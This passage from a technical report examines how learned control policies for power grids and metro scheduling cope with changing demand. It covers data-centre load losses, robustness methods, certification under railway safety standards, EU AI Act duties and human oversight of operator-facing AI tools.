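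Engineers can add known common causes to a simulator by hand, such as a storm that removes several lines at once, but they must also specify how often each one occurs. The 3/n rule applies to their records as well. Twenty years without such a storm show only that such storms occur less than about once every 2,400 days.

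## Staying within limits when demand changes

Even ordinary operation can expose a policy to conditions it wasn't trained on. Demand and the weather change every day, and over a few years new equipment changes how customers use the network. Distribution shift is the difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and those in which it is used.

A forecast error is the difference between what operators expected and what happened. If cloud reaches a solar farm twenty minutes early, the forecast is wrong for four five-minute steps and then right again. A fast fluctuation can begin and end between two decisions. If 50 electric cars in one neighbourhood start charging at 7 kW when a cheap night rate begins, demand jumps by 350 kW, and a policy that acts every five minutes can only respond afterwards. A lasting change shifts average demand. Once most homes there have an electric car,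 every evening differs from the training data.

Data centres cause all of these problems. Eubanks (2025), an engineer at Missouri's utility regulator, attached a white paper on large loads to her *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony*. The paper is from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. Demand from large customers is hard to forecast because many give operators no consumption plan in advance and some use less when prices rise. One data centre went from about 450 MW to 40 MW in 36 seconds. In Texas, as of April 2025, large customers had applied to connect a total of 136 GW by 2030, on a grid with a record peak of about 85 GW. Some of these projects will never be built, because developers apply in several regions before choosing one. But demand may still change long before the grid does, because a data centre building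 takes 12 to 18 months to construct and a transmission line can take ten years.

### A margin for forecast errors

The simplest protection is to keep the forecast flow some way below the limit. Suppose a line has a limit of 100 MW and a forecast flow of 90 MW, and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 5 MW. The limit is two standard deviations away, so the flow exceeds it with a probability of 2.3%. Reducing this to 0.1% takes 3.09 standard deviations, and the forecast flow must stay below

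100 − 3.09 × 5 ≈ 84.5 MW

The operator gives up 5.5 MW of useful capacity. If redispatch replaces it at €40 per MWh, this costs €220 an hour, or €1.9 million over a year in which every hour has the same forecast. Giving up the capacity prevents about 190 hours of mostly slight overload in that year. That is poor value if operators could clear the overloads a few minutes later, but may be good value on a line whose loss would start a cascade.

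The calculation also depends on the correlation between errors and the shape of their distribution. Suppose the errors come from 25 solar plants, each with a standard deviation of 1 MW. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the total standard deviation is √25, or 5 MW. If the same clouds affect several plants and the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the total rises to √(25 + 25 × 24 × 0.2), or about 12 MW. The last row of the table keeps the standard deviation at 5 MW but uses a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom).

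| Forecast errors | Chance of overload at 90 MW | Chance of overload at 84.5 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Normal, correlation of 0.2 | 20% | 10% |
| Heavy-tailed | 2.0% | 0.6% |

With correlated errors, the wider margin fails about 100 times as often as planned. Heavy tails are harder to notice, because at 90 MW they make an overload slightly less likely than the normal distribution does. But an error of more than 25 MW occurs about once in 600 forecasts with the heavy-tailed distribution, compared with once in 3.5 million if errors are normal. Setting the margin by CVaR would take the size of the overloads into account, but it also requires knowing the tail.

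### Data centres that disconnect together

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia, causing a permanent fault. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that automatic equipment at both ends of the line repeatedly tried to reconnect it, and each attempt made the voltage dip again. There were six dips in 82 seconds, and protection cleared each one within 66 milliseconds, as designed.

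Many data centres nearby had a control scheme that typically moved the site to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute. The site then stayed on backup power until staff reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at once. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand in total, and local voltage rose to 1.07 times its nominal value before operators brought it down.

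No margin based on ordinary forecast errors would cover this 1,500 MW loss. If 25 data centres of 60 MW each disconnected independently on one day in 100, the standard deviation of their total demand would be about 30 MW, and losing all of them at once would be an event of roughly 50 standard deviations. But the data centres shared a rule for counting dips, so one broken component was enough to disconnect them together.

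During the event, attempts to reconnect a faulty line also led customers to disconnect from the grid, and NERC advises engineers to consider this when they set up automatic reconnection. Many L2RPN teams used automatic reconnection, but Grid2Op can't simulate this effect because it fixes demand in advance.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, traces it to a mechanical failure on another 230 kV line in Northern Virginia. Data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, and a second group using 1,099 MW then disconnected. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, which matches the fall in its overall demand but is less than the two groups combined. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) gives roughly 3,000 MW. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes by reducing generation.

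This was the same chain reaction as in Spain in 2025, except that customers disconnected instead of generators. PJM notes that wind and solar inverters had also disconnected too readily during minor disturbances, until the industry agreed on voluntary guidelines in 2019. CIGRE USNC (2025) reports that Ireland's grid company had recorded three sudden losses of data centre demand by May 2025, the largest of 321 MW.

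Data centres that stay connected can also disturb the grid. When thousands of processors train an AI model together, they alternate between computing, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging data, which takes less. Chatterjee (2026) puts the frequency of the resulting swings in demand at 0.1 to 1 Hz and 5 to 59 Hz, and warns that they may reinforce the grid's natural oscillations. *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads* (Yazdanpanah, 2025) reports that the demand of one large load in Texas swung by about 50 MW at 23 Hz.

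NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) concludes that such events leave little or no room for real-time response. The most direct remedy is therefore to change the settings that disconnect the data centres. In May 2026, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) called on grid companies to take seven actions, including collecting each site's protection settings and maximum rate of change, and installing fault recorders. Researchers would need the same data to reproduce these events in a training simulator. The alert is not binding. The federal energy regulator has ordered a first set of enforceable standards by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect rules on staying connected through a disturbance until 2027.

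### Training on a range of conditions

A policy has more to do when forecasts are wrong or conditions change gradually. Developers usually prepare it by varying demand, solar output or equipment failures between simulated episodes, so that it can't rely on one set of values. This assumes that the training range includes the real conditions, and that quantities rise and fall together in the simulator as they do in reality. For example, if a simulator switches each of 25 data centres on or off independently with equal probability, all 25 are off together only once in about 34 million draws on average. The range should also include different grid layouts, since Malik lists poor performance on unseen layouts among the obstacles to real use. A very wide range can make the policy overcautious, as training on too many storms does.

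Robust optimisation replaces the average over these conditions with the worst case:

maximise over π the smallest J(π, m), subject to Cᵢ(π, m) ≤ bᵢ for every model m in the set M

Each model m describes one way the grid might behave. Suppose a line is overloaded by 12 MW, and engineers know only that each megawatt of redispatch lowers its flow by 0.4 to 0.6 MW. Removing the overload takes 24 MW of redispatch at the middle value and 30 MW in the worst case, so a robust policy redispatches an extra 6 MW. If another line is out for maintenance and the true figure is 0.3, even 30 MW removes only 9 MW of the overload. A larger set M would have included this case, but if the set is large enough, no policy can meet the limits under every model.

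In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) tested a policy with noisy measurements and with an incorrect grid model. They used a real local network in simulated future conditions, with more solar panels, electric cars and heat pumps but few measuring points. A classifier first predicts whether the network is breaking a limit, and a learned policy then decides how much power to curtail. With correct grid data, this method cut the total size of the violations by 98.9%. Noise made almost no difference. An incorrect grid model did more harm, but the policy still removed most of the violations.

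This is plausible because random noise pushes successive decisions in different directions, while a wrong line resistance pushes them all the same way. A grid company may therefore benefit more from correcting its network records than from buying better meters. The total can also hide a severe violation at one address, and the policy can't correct a problem that the classifier misses.

### Forecasts and better measurements

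A policy can act before demand changes if its observation includes a forecast. In the earlier example of a town with its own power plant, the plant had to raise its output one step before demand reached 190 MW. If the forecast were only 170 MW, waiting would look safe, but the line would overload when demand reached 190 MW. Training should include forecasts with realistic errors, because a policy trained only on perfect forecasts has no incentive to allow for them.

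Operators can reduce some errors by combining the forecast with new measurements. Suppose the forecast is 90 MW with a standard deviation of 5 MW, and a meter shows 96 MW with a standard deviation of 2.5 MW. The meter's standard deviation is half the forecast's, so its reading gets four times the weight. The combined estimate is 94.8 MW, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 MW, and the margin for a 0.1% risk shrinks from 15.5 MW to about 7 MW.

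*Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) tested a more advanced version of this idea, which can handle errors that don't follow a normal distribution. The researchers trained PPO policies to adjust generators and reconnect lines, then froze the policies and ran each one on the same scenarios with uncorrected, corrected and true demand values. The correction raised the return, bringing it closer to the return with true values. It helped more when demand was more uncertain than in training, so part of the harm from distribution shift came from poor information rather than from the policy. The simulator uses a simplified power-flow model that leaves out voltage, so the test does not cover events like those in Virginia.

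This approach is less accurate when demand changes suddenly. If demand halves and the meter correctly shows 40 MW, the same weights give an estimate of 50 MW, because the calculation treats part of the drop as measurement error.

### Adapting while in use

Online adaptation keeps changing the policy, or its model of the grid, during operation. The main difficulty is choosing how fast it should learn. Suppose a controller corrects its demand forecast by a fixed share of the latest error at each five-minute step, and demand rises permanently by 20 MW. With a share of 5%, the remaining error takes about 27 steps, or two and a quarter hours, to fall to 5 MW. With a share of 50%, it takes two steps, but the correction follows random noise more closely. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 MW, it gives the correction a standard deviation of 2.9 MW instead of 0.8 MW.

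Meta-learning tries to shorten this period by training on many related tasks, so that the policy needs only a little new experience to adapt. *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (2026) applies it to restoring important customers after a blackout, using local generators and batteries. The researchers compared their method with a standard meta-learning method and with model predictive control, which replans at every step. They used 15 scenarios with different demand, renewable output and forecast errors. In one scenario, their policy charged the batteries during a windy period instead of reconnecting more customers immediately. Model predictive control used up its reserves and later had to disconnect customers again.

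Adaptation is suitable only when the new conditions last long enough to learn from and mistakes in the meantime are tolerable. A mistake during restoration may leave some customers waiting longer for power, but on a fully loaded grid it could overload a line, so a fixed shield still has to check the actions of a policy that is learning.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

Another option is to detect when conditions no longer resemble the training data and hand over to a simpler fallback controller. Checking each measurement separately isn't enough. Suppose demand in two neighbouring towns has a correlation of 0.9, and today one town is 1.5 standard deviations above its average while the other is 1.5 below. Neither value is unusual alone. A measure that allows for the correlation is

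D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

where x and y are the two deviations in standard deviations and ρ is here the correlation. It gives D = 6.7, compared with 1.5 if both towns were above average. Such a pattern could appear if a company moved its computing from one data centre to another, which the white paper that Eubanks attached describes as a common possibility.

If the threshold produces a false alarm in one step out of 1,000, a grid policy hands over control about nine times in a 30-day month. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but may delay detection of a real change until after the grid has left its last recoverable state. In Virginia in 2024, a detector would have had 16 seconds between the first dip and the third.

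An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. Vanfretti (2026) analysed power swings at a data centre substation in Virginia that appeared after a nearby line went out of service. The swings looked like grid instability, but longer records showed that the data centre's own demand was rising and falling. A fallback controller that responded to instability would have addressed the wrong problem. The fallback may also depend on the same outdated line limits or demand patterns as the policy, in which case handing over control achieves little.

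### Crowded platforms and longer trains

A surge in passengers reduces the number of trains a metro line can handle, because people need longer to get on and off. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Passenger-Oriented Train Rescheduling with Flexible Train Composition* (Liu, Oliveira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) models the Beijing metro and requires at least 120 seconds between one train's departure and the next one's arrival. If every train stops for 60 seconds, a platform can handle one every 180 seconds, or 20 an hour, but only 17 an hour if crowding lengthens the stops to 90 seconds.

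Suppose 14,000 passengers an hour want to travel and each train holds 800. With 20 trains an hour, each carries 700, but with 17 there are more than 800 passengers per train, so some stay on the platform and the next stop takes even longer. A policy that assumed 60-second stops would schedule trains too close together, and the signals would hold them outside the station.

Liu and colleagues respond to changing demand mainly by changing the length of trains. At one train every four minutes, trains of two units carry up to 12,000 passengers an hour and trains of four units carry 24,000. They divide the work between learning and model predictive control:

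1. A neural network receives the number of waiting passengers, the expected demand and the number of spare train units in each depot. It chooses how many units each train has and the order of trains that share a depot.
2. An optimiser takes these choices as fixed and calculates arrival and departure times that respect the headways, running times and minimum stops.
3. The controller carries out the first four-minute step of the plan, then repeats the process with new data.

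Whole-number choices slow the optimiser down, so neural networks make those choices and the optimiser only adjusts times. The system tries fifteen networks in turn until one produces choices that allow a valid timetable. If all fail, it uses a simple rule that generally keeps trains at their present length. The networks were trained by supervised learning on 96,000 solved examples, and the researchers suggest reinforcement learning as a next step.

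For single plans, the networks found workable choices in about 99% of cases, and with the backup rule every plan was valid. The table shows results over 30 consecutive steps on three lines with 45 stations. Passenger delay and operating expense are combined into one score, and the loss compares this score with that of an optimiser given up to ten minutes. A negative loss means a better score than the optimiser's.

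| Method | Average time | Longest time | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser, full problem | 51 s | 240 s | −0.2% | 13% |
| Optimiser, simplified problem | 6.8 s | 240 s | 0.5% | 21% |
| Learning, full timetable problem | 6.5 s | 91 s | 4.9% | 93% |
| Learning, simplified timetable problem | 0.15 s | 0.31 s | 5.5% | 127% |

The third method is hardly faster on average than the simplified optimiser and has a larger loss, but it never reached the four-minute time limit. The last method is far faster than the others, but in its worst case the score was more than twice as bad as the benchmark. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger losses to the backup rule. Keeping trains at their present length is always possible and counts as a valid plan in the model, but it may leave many people on the platform during a surge.

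The tests are weak evidence of how the trained networks would handle real surges in demand. Stops in the model don't get longer when platforms are crowded, and passenger numbers in testing vary around the same averages as in training. The numbers follow a Poisson distribution, so if the average is 900 passengers, the standard deviation is only 30, and a doubling, such as a concert might cause, would practically never occur. The averages come from January 2020. The pandemic sharply reduced travel in Beijing within weeks, so running the networks on passenger data from that February would be a simple test of how they handle a lasting change.

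## Evidence, certification and human oversight before real use

Nearly all results so far come from simulators. A grid or railway company needs evidence from its own network before it lets a learned policy act alone. It can collect this evidence in stages, giving the policy more authority at each one.

### From simulator to service

| Stage | What the policy does | What the stage can show | What it can't show |
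|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Proposes actions for recorded situations | How it reacts to real measurements, including faulty ones | What would have happened after its actions |
| High-fidelity simulation | Controls a detailed model | Effects on voltage, protection and other equipment | Errors that the model shares with the company's records |
| Operation without authority | Receives live data, but nobody acts on its proposals | Speed, data problems, how often it proposes something unsafe | Effects on the network or on staff |
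| Advice to staff | Suggests actions that a person may carry out | Whether staff understand and use the suggestions | How it would perform alone |
| Limited automatic action | Carries out a few small, reversible actions | The real effects of those actions | The effects of larger actions, or of many policies at once |

Replay needs few resources, but it works only until the policy chooses a different action from the one recorded. Suppose a line reached a loading of 1.05 at 14:00 and operators relieved it by redispatch. If the policy would have switched a line instead, the measurements from 14:05 onwards describe a grid on which that switching never happened. The company then needs a simulator to continue the test.

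A detailed simulator can include the protection settings and voltage behaviour that Grid2Op leaves out. Engineers can also test the policy by deliberately feeding it bad data. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) did this in Grid2Op with programs that disturb a congestion controller's observations. With random disturbances at a rate of 20%, the controller survived for about 95% of its usual time, though it took more actions to earn the same reward. A disturbance program that used reinforcement learning reduced all three performance measures to below 30% of their normal values. Random disturbances are therefore a lenient test, as Hoppe and colleagues' results also suggest.

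Running the policy without authority to act, often called shadow mode, exposes it to situations that nobody thought to simulate, but useful cases are scarce. If a grid has 20 serious overloads in a year, most of the year's 105,120 five-minute steps provide little useful evidence. Even if the policy's proposals were sound in all 20 cases, the true share of bad proposals during serious overloads could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

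Once the policy advises staff, the results depend on both the policy and the staff. If the policy makes ten bad suggestions and staff reject nine, the operating record will contain only one bad outcome. The company also has to keep a record of the rejected suggestions, because they show what the policy would have done alone.

A company might let the policy take limited actions automatically, such as changing a battery's output by up to 5 MW or switching between two substation layouts that both meet N-1 security. A year of good results would support allowing those actions but would provide little support for allowing broader ones.

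### How rare a dangerous failure must be

Railway engineers use the safety integrity level (SIL) to set a target for dangerous failures. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the tolerable rates for each safety function, which are below one failure per 100 million hours at SIL 4, the highest level, and below one per ten million hours at SIL 3. The paper equates SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years, which is roughly the strict end of the SIL 4 range. The lenient end is one failure in about 11,000 years.

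Testing alone can't demonstrate the failure rate required for SIL 4. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating even the upper limit would take 300 million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 trains would have to run day and night for 34 years, and any change to the software during that time would cast doubt on the evidence from earlier hours.

The learning train shield by Feng, Zhu and colleagues has a guarantee of at most one failure in ten million runs, which would not be enough for SIL 4. If a run takes 15 minutes, that allows four failures in ten million hours, 40 times the SIL 4 limit.

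Under the software standards, engineers state each requirement, trace it to the part of the program that fulfils it, and have other people review and test that part. This is difficult with a neural network, because no identifiable group of weights corresponds to a requirement such as "brake before the end of the movement authority". *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* says that current standards do not fully address such problems and that companies do not currently use AI for safety-critical tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track.

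### What railway standards say about machine learning

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) found that no method existed for certifying software that contained machine learning. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), EN 50128, the European railway software standard at the time, recognised AI as useful for predicting faults and supporting maintenance, but only at SIL 0, the level for software with no safety-critical role. The standard did not recommend AI at any higher level.

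In November 2023, CENELEC, the European body that publishes electrical standards, replaced EN 50128 with EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023). According to the Slovak edition of EN 50716, the national versions of EN 50128 and of EN 50657, an older standard for software on trains, lapse on 30 October 2026.

EN 50716 includes artificial intelligence and machine learning in its table of software techniques. According to a notice from BSI, the British standards body, the entry for Basic Integrity (the level below SIL 1) is a dash, which means that the standard neither recommends them nor advises against them at that level.

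A draft amendment, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), went out for comment on 3 April 2026, with publication planned for April 2027. It will not open safety functions to learned policies. According to *Railway Applications*, a summary by the German standards body DIN, the amendment adds no technical requirements and mainly gives guidance on using AI tools while developing software. A tool that helps an engineer find mistakes in interlocking code raises different questions from a neural network inside the interlocking. BSI's notice also mentions examples of AI for areas that are not safety-critical, which could include the rescheduling policies described earlier.

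### Certifying a shield or certifying a policy

A fixed shield fits these standards much better than a policy. The braking test for a train is one formula with a few inputs, so engineers can prove the formula, check that the code matches it, and test the code at its limits. The certificate must also cover everything the formula depends on, including the position sensors, the assumed braking rate and the computer. The shield needs its own protected share of computing time so that a fault in the policy can't delay it.

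A company that certifies the shield can retrain the policy every month without changing the shield. If it had certified the policy instead, it would have to produce most of the evidence again after each retraining, because the weights would have changed. The shield's certificate also wouldn't have to cover how well the policy drives. A policy that ran trains between stations at 20 km/h would still be safe in the sense that the certificate covers.

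The division is less clear on a transmission grid. A shield there relies on a power-flow model, hundreds of measurements, line limits from company records and often a demand forecast. All of these would need assurance. A grid also has no fallback as safe as braking a train. Certifying a shield for a battery or a single inverter would be much easier than for the whole network.

### Proving what a neural network will do

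Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every possible input, where testing covers only a sample. Take a small network that sets a battery's output u, in megawatts, from a fall in frequency x, in tenths of a hertz:

u = 2 max(x, 0) − 2 max(x − 1, 0)

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 3 and the battery must never supply more than 4 MW. The quickest method bounds each term separately. The first lies between 0 and 6 and the second between 0 and 4, so u can't exceed 6. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the 4 MW limit holds.

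A more exact method splits the problem wherever a term switches on. For x up to 1, the second term is zero and u = 2x, which is at most 2. Above 1, both terms are active and u = 2x − 2(x − 1) = 2. This proves that the battery never supplies more than 2 MW for any x in the range.

Each unit in a network of this kind is either on or off, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The maximum is about a million for 20 units and more than 10¹⁵⁴ for a modest policy with two layers of 256 units. Verification software can rule out large groups of combinations at once, but its computing time can still grow exponentially with network size.

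The size of the grid also makes verification harder. To prove that a policy's actions respect N-1 security on a grid with 186 lines, the verifier has to combine the policy's neural network with 187 versions of the power-flow equations, one for the intact grid and one for each line outage. The proof has to cover every topology the policy might choose and all permitted levels of demand. The full AC power-flow equations are also much harder to handle than the linear pieces in the battery example.

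Most of this work is unnecessary for the monotone frequency policies of Cui and colleagues, because one proof covers them all. That approach requires a theorem about the task, and nobody has one for choosing among thousands of topology actions. A proof also holds only if the line limits it assumes are correct.

### European law after the 2026 amendments

The main technical duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which include risk management, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties and rewrote the definition of a safety component, on which much of the classification depends.

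Annex III of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) with the latest changes marked, covers AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. The high-risk duties apply to these systems from 2 December 2027. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for efficiency, convenience or user assistance unrelated to safety do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

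Under this test, a policy that switches lines by itself to relieve overloads is probably a safety component, since a bad action could start a cascade. The same policy might not be exempt even if it only advised operators, because advice about an overload concerns safety. The case for exemption would be stronger for a policy that only reduces energy losses and operates behind a separate shield.

Railways fall under Section B of Annex I, so most of the Act does not apply to them directly. Railway legislation must first adopt corresponding requirements, which is expected "in due course" under the Act. The high-risk duties for Annex I start on 2 August 2028, but they will not apply to a learned driving policy until that happens. A rescheduling tool that only improves punctuality probably isn't a safety component, as long as the interlocking still rejects conflicting routes.

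High-risk systems already on the market before the rules start to apply to them are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Retraining could make the exemption hard to apply. If a grid company updates a policy's weights every winter, the design is in one sense unchanged, but the policy may behave quite differently.

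The amendments also make staged trials easier. Providers of Annex III systems could already test them in real conditions under an approved plan. Member states may now allow similar tests of railway systems if they first adopt detailed rules and notify the European Commission.

### Systems that advise staff

Deutsche Bahn has used an AI assistant on the S-Bahn, the suburban railways around large German cities. The tool calculates several ways to resolve a conflict in real time, and traffic controllers choose between them. The company estimates that the tool avoided 58,000 minutes of delay in one year in Stuttgart, Munich and the Rhine-Main region, or about 160 minutes a day across the three networks, according to an undated report by the Czech news outlet České noviny. The company was also testing the tool on the line to the island of Sylt, where freight, regional and long-distance trains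 share the track.

České noviny does not say whether the assistant uses reinforcement learning. The saving also depends on an estimate of what controllers would have done without the assistant. Deutsche Bahn could measure the saving more reliably by switching the assistant off on randomly chosen days.

On the German network, a more ambitious policy that coordinated the speeds of many trains would have no direct way to send its instructions to most of them. According to Bloomberg's *Century-Old Signals Hold Back Advance of AI Trains in Germany* (2026), only 683 km of more than 33,000 km had ETCS at the end of 2025, and nearly a fifth of the interlockings were still mechanical. Bloomberg describes AI of that kind as something for the future.

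For transmission grids, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, which offers control room operators several plans for relieving congestion. It can alert them when it recommends an action it has not suggested before, and they keep full control. The paper describes AI-based decision support in control rooms as still at an early stage. The 2026 regulation applies the label "AI-based" even to systems based on search and optimisation, so a tool with that label may involve no reinforcement learning.

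AI4REALNET, a European research project, uses reinforcement learning alongside imitation learning and other methods. Its partners include the grid companies RTE and TenneT, and it extends Grid2Op, Flatland and an air traffic simulator so people can take part in tests. The project covers full human control, joint learning by people and AI, and full automation. Its report to the EU for the year to September 2025, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* (CORDIS), lists 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, including simulated failures and cyberattacks. The report also describes protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust, but gives no results from operators. One of the project's imitation-learning agents outperformed deep reinforcement learning, much as in the earlier topology experiments.

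In *AINETUS*, a 2026 presentation, Bessa said the partners planned to combine the project's software on a machine at RTE in April 2026. The software includes a program that tries to predict when a learned controller is about to fail, so that a person can take over. The project runs until March 2027.

### What a person can do in the time available

Bessa notes that people remain accountable for decisions even when AI supplies the recommendations. But operators can only oversee a decision if they have time to think about it. If checking a plan takes two minutes, comparing three plans takes six, which is acceptable for a slight overload on many lines. For events as fast as the data centre disconnections in Virginia, people have to decide beforehand what the policy may do and which fixed equipment can override it.

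Some designs let the policy act unless a person objects within a set time, such as 60 seconds. This saves time on routine decisions, but an operator who is busy with another problem approves the action by default. Operators are busiest during disturbances, when a policy is most likely to be wrong.

Alarms compete for operators' attention, as they did in SBB's control room in 2005, and a failure predictor like AI4REALNET's would add more. Suppose a policy fails in one of every 1,000 decisions, and the predictor catches 90% of the failures but also raises a false alarm in 2% of the other decisions. With a decision every five minutes, operators would get about six alarms a day, and only one in 23 would be real. After a few weeks, many operators would stop checking the alarms closely.

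Over-reliance can make a more accurate policy more dangerous. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 20 are wrong, and staff catch 90% of the errors, so two get through. A new version makes only ten errors, but staff have come to trust it and catch only half of them, so five get through. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be aware of the risk of over-reliance and be able to override or stop the system. A company could measure how often staff catch errors by inserting known bad suggestions into training exercises.

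Operators' skills may fade too. An operator who used to resolve 100 overloads a year might resolve five once a tool handles the rest, and those five would probably be the hardest. Training from colleagues may not make up for the lost practice. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, report that expert operators' growing workload leaves them little capacity to train newcomers. They suggest that an AI assistant could help trainees explore grid behaviour in simulation tools. This might build skill if trainees also practise without the assistant.

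*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) argued that operators and machines should adapt to each other to handle the grid's growing complexity, and that a fully autonomous grid was the wrong response. Control rooms had usually responded by adding applications and screens. Giving operators a learned policy on yet another screen would continue that practice.

### When many operators use AI

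Overseeing one policy at a time could miss problems that appear only when many companies use such policies. Tapia and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, looked for these problems in a simplified electricity market. They cite 2024 guidelines from the US Department of Homeland Security, which list failures in how AI is introduced as one of three main risks to critical infrastructure, along with attacks that use AI and weaknesses that AI creates.

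Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted an existing model with two kinds of operator. Generators choose how much power to produce, and aggregators choose how much demand to serve. All of them lose if production and consumption don't match. At each step, one randomly chosen operator may change its decision. It picks action a with probability

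P(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(a′))

where u(a) is the operator's benefit from the action and the sum covers all the actions it can consider. A higher T makes it choose the best action more often, but bad choices always remain possible.

The researchers modelled AI in four ways: a wider choice of actions, more frequent decisions, more reliable communication, and a higher T. They ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps, with up to 12 AI-equipped operators of each kind. Only the wider choice of actions caused trouble. In that setting, operators with AI could consider every action, while the others considered only those close to their current one.

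With three AI-equipped operators of each kind, total welfare rose quickly and stayed near its maximum of about zero, ending at around −16,000 on average. With more operators, welfare rose faster, but in a growing number of runs it then fell towards a stable level of about −4.5 million.

For example, suppose production matches demand when each generator produces 100 MW. A generator limited to changes of 5 MW can mistakenly create a gap of at most 5 MW, which the next operator can close. A generator that can choose any output from 0 to 200 MW can create a gap of 100 MW, which operators limited to 5 MW changes would need 20 moves to close. Tapia and colleagues conclude that the limited operators act as a buffer.

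They recommend human oversight or limits on what AI may do, but limits that are too tight also reduce welfare. When they restricted the AI-equipped operators to nearby actions, the decline disappeared, but welfare settled at about −970,000. That is far better than −4.5 million, but about 60 times as far from zero as the result with three AI-equipped operators of each kind.

RAND's popular summary misleadingly describes the experiment as simulations of "a working power grid". In the model, lines do not overload, failures do not cascade, and operators do not learn. RAND also says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves, but in the paper those operators steadied the system.

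The finding is fragile. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original model's results. Their version has a state with near-zero welfare that the original study did not report, and the decline they describe starts from that state. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it presents its conclusions as suggestions for further research. The model also lacks a central operator who can coordinate a correction, which a transmission grid has. The experiment is better evidence for limiting the size of each automatic action than for any particular number of companies that can safely use AI.
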